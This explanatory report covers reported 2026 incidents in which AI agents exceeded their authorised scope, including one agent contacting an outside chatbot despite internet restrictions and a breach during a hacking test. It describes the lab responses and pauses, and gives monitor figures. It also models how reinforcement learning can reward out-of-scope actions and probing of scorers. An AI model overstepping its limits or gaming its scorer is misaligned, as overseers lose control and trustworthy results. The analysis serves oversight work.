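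OpenAI responded on 20 July by shutting down the service that runs agents' computing environments during training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Some workloads resumed under the stronger controls, and others remained paused.

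A second set of restrictions followed on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Most of it moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

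In September, OpenAI published the first six in a regular series of reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

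### Did reinforcement learning cause the behaviour?

Reinforcement learning could produce behaviour like this. Suppose that going beyond its authorised scope raises an agent's chance of success during training from 30% to 50%. If the trainer detects this with probability $d$ and then subtracts a penalty $c$ from the reward, the expected gain from going out of scope is

$$0.5 - 0.3 - dc = 0.2 - dc$$

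With a penalty of 1, the reward discourages violations only if the trainer catches more than one in five. If the trainer catches fewer, training makes violations more likely. An agent trained on many automatically scored tasks might also learn that finding out how the scorer works raises its score, and then do so in a test where the score no longer affects its weights.

The incidents are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of hacking skills, so the task itself encouraged agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems. The instructions, the harness and the agents' messages to one another may all have contributed. Persistence doesn't point specifically to reinforcement learning either, since KLong's agent acquired most of its persistence by imitating another model's long attempts. The GPT-6.1 Astra report describes a failure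 to stay within scope, which could mean that training rewarded violations or did too little to discourage them, or that the model misunderstood its limits.

OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning reduces the immediate danger whatever caused the behaviour, because large numbers of agents use tools inside the company's research environment during such training. The decision to pause is therefore not an admission that the training was the cause. OpenAI describes the pause as an opportunity to improve containment and monitoring. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, in the same sealed environment and with the same instructions, would be much better evidence of cause.

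Incident reports also don't show how common such behaviour is, because they describe failures but don't include the number of uneventful runs. Anthropic has published some of the missing totals for its internal agents. In August 2026, its monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month, according to Mint. This isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because some of the blocked actions may have been harmless and the monitor may have missed harmful ones. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.
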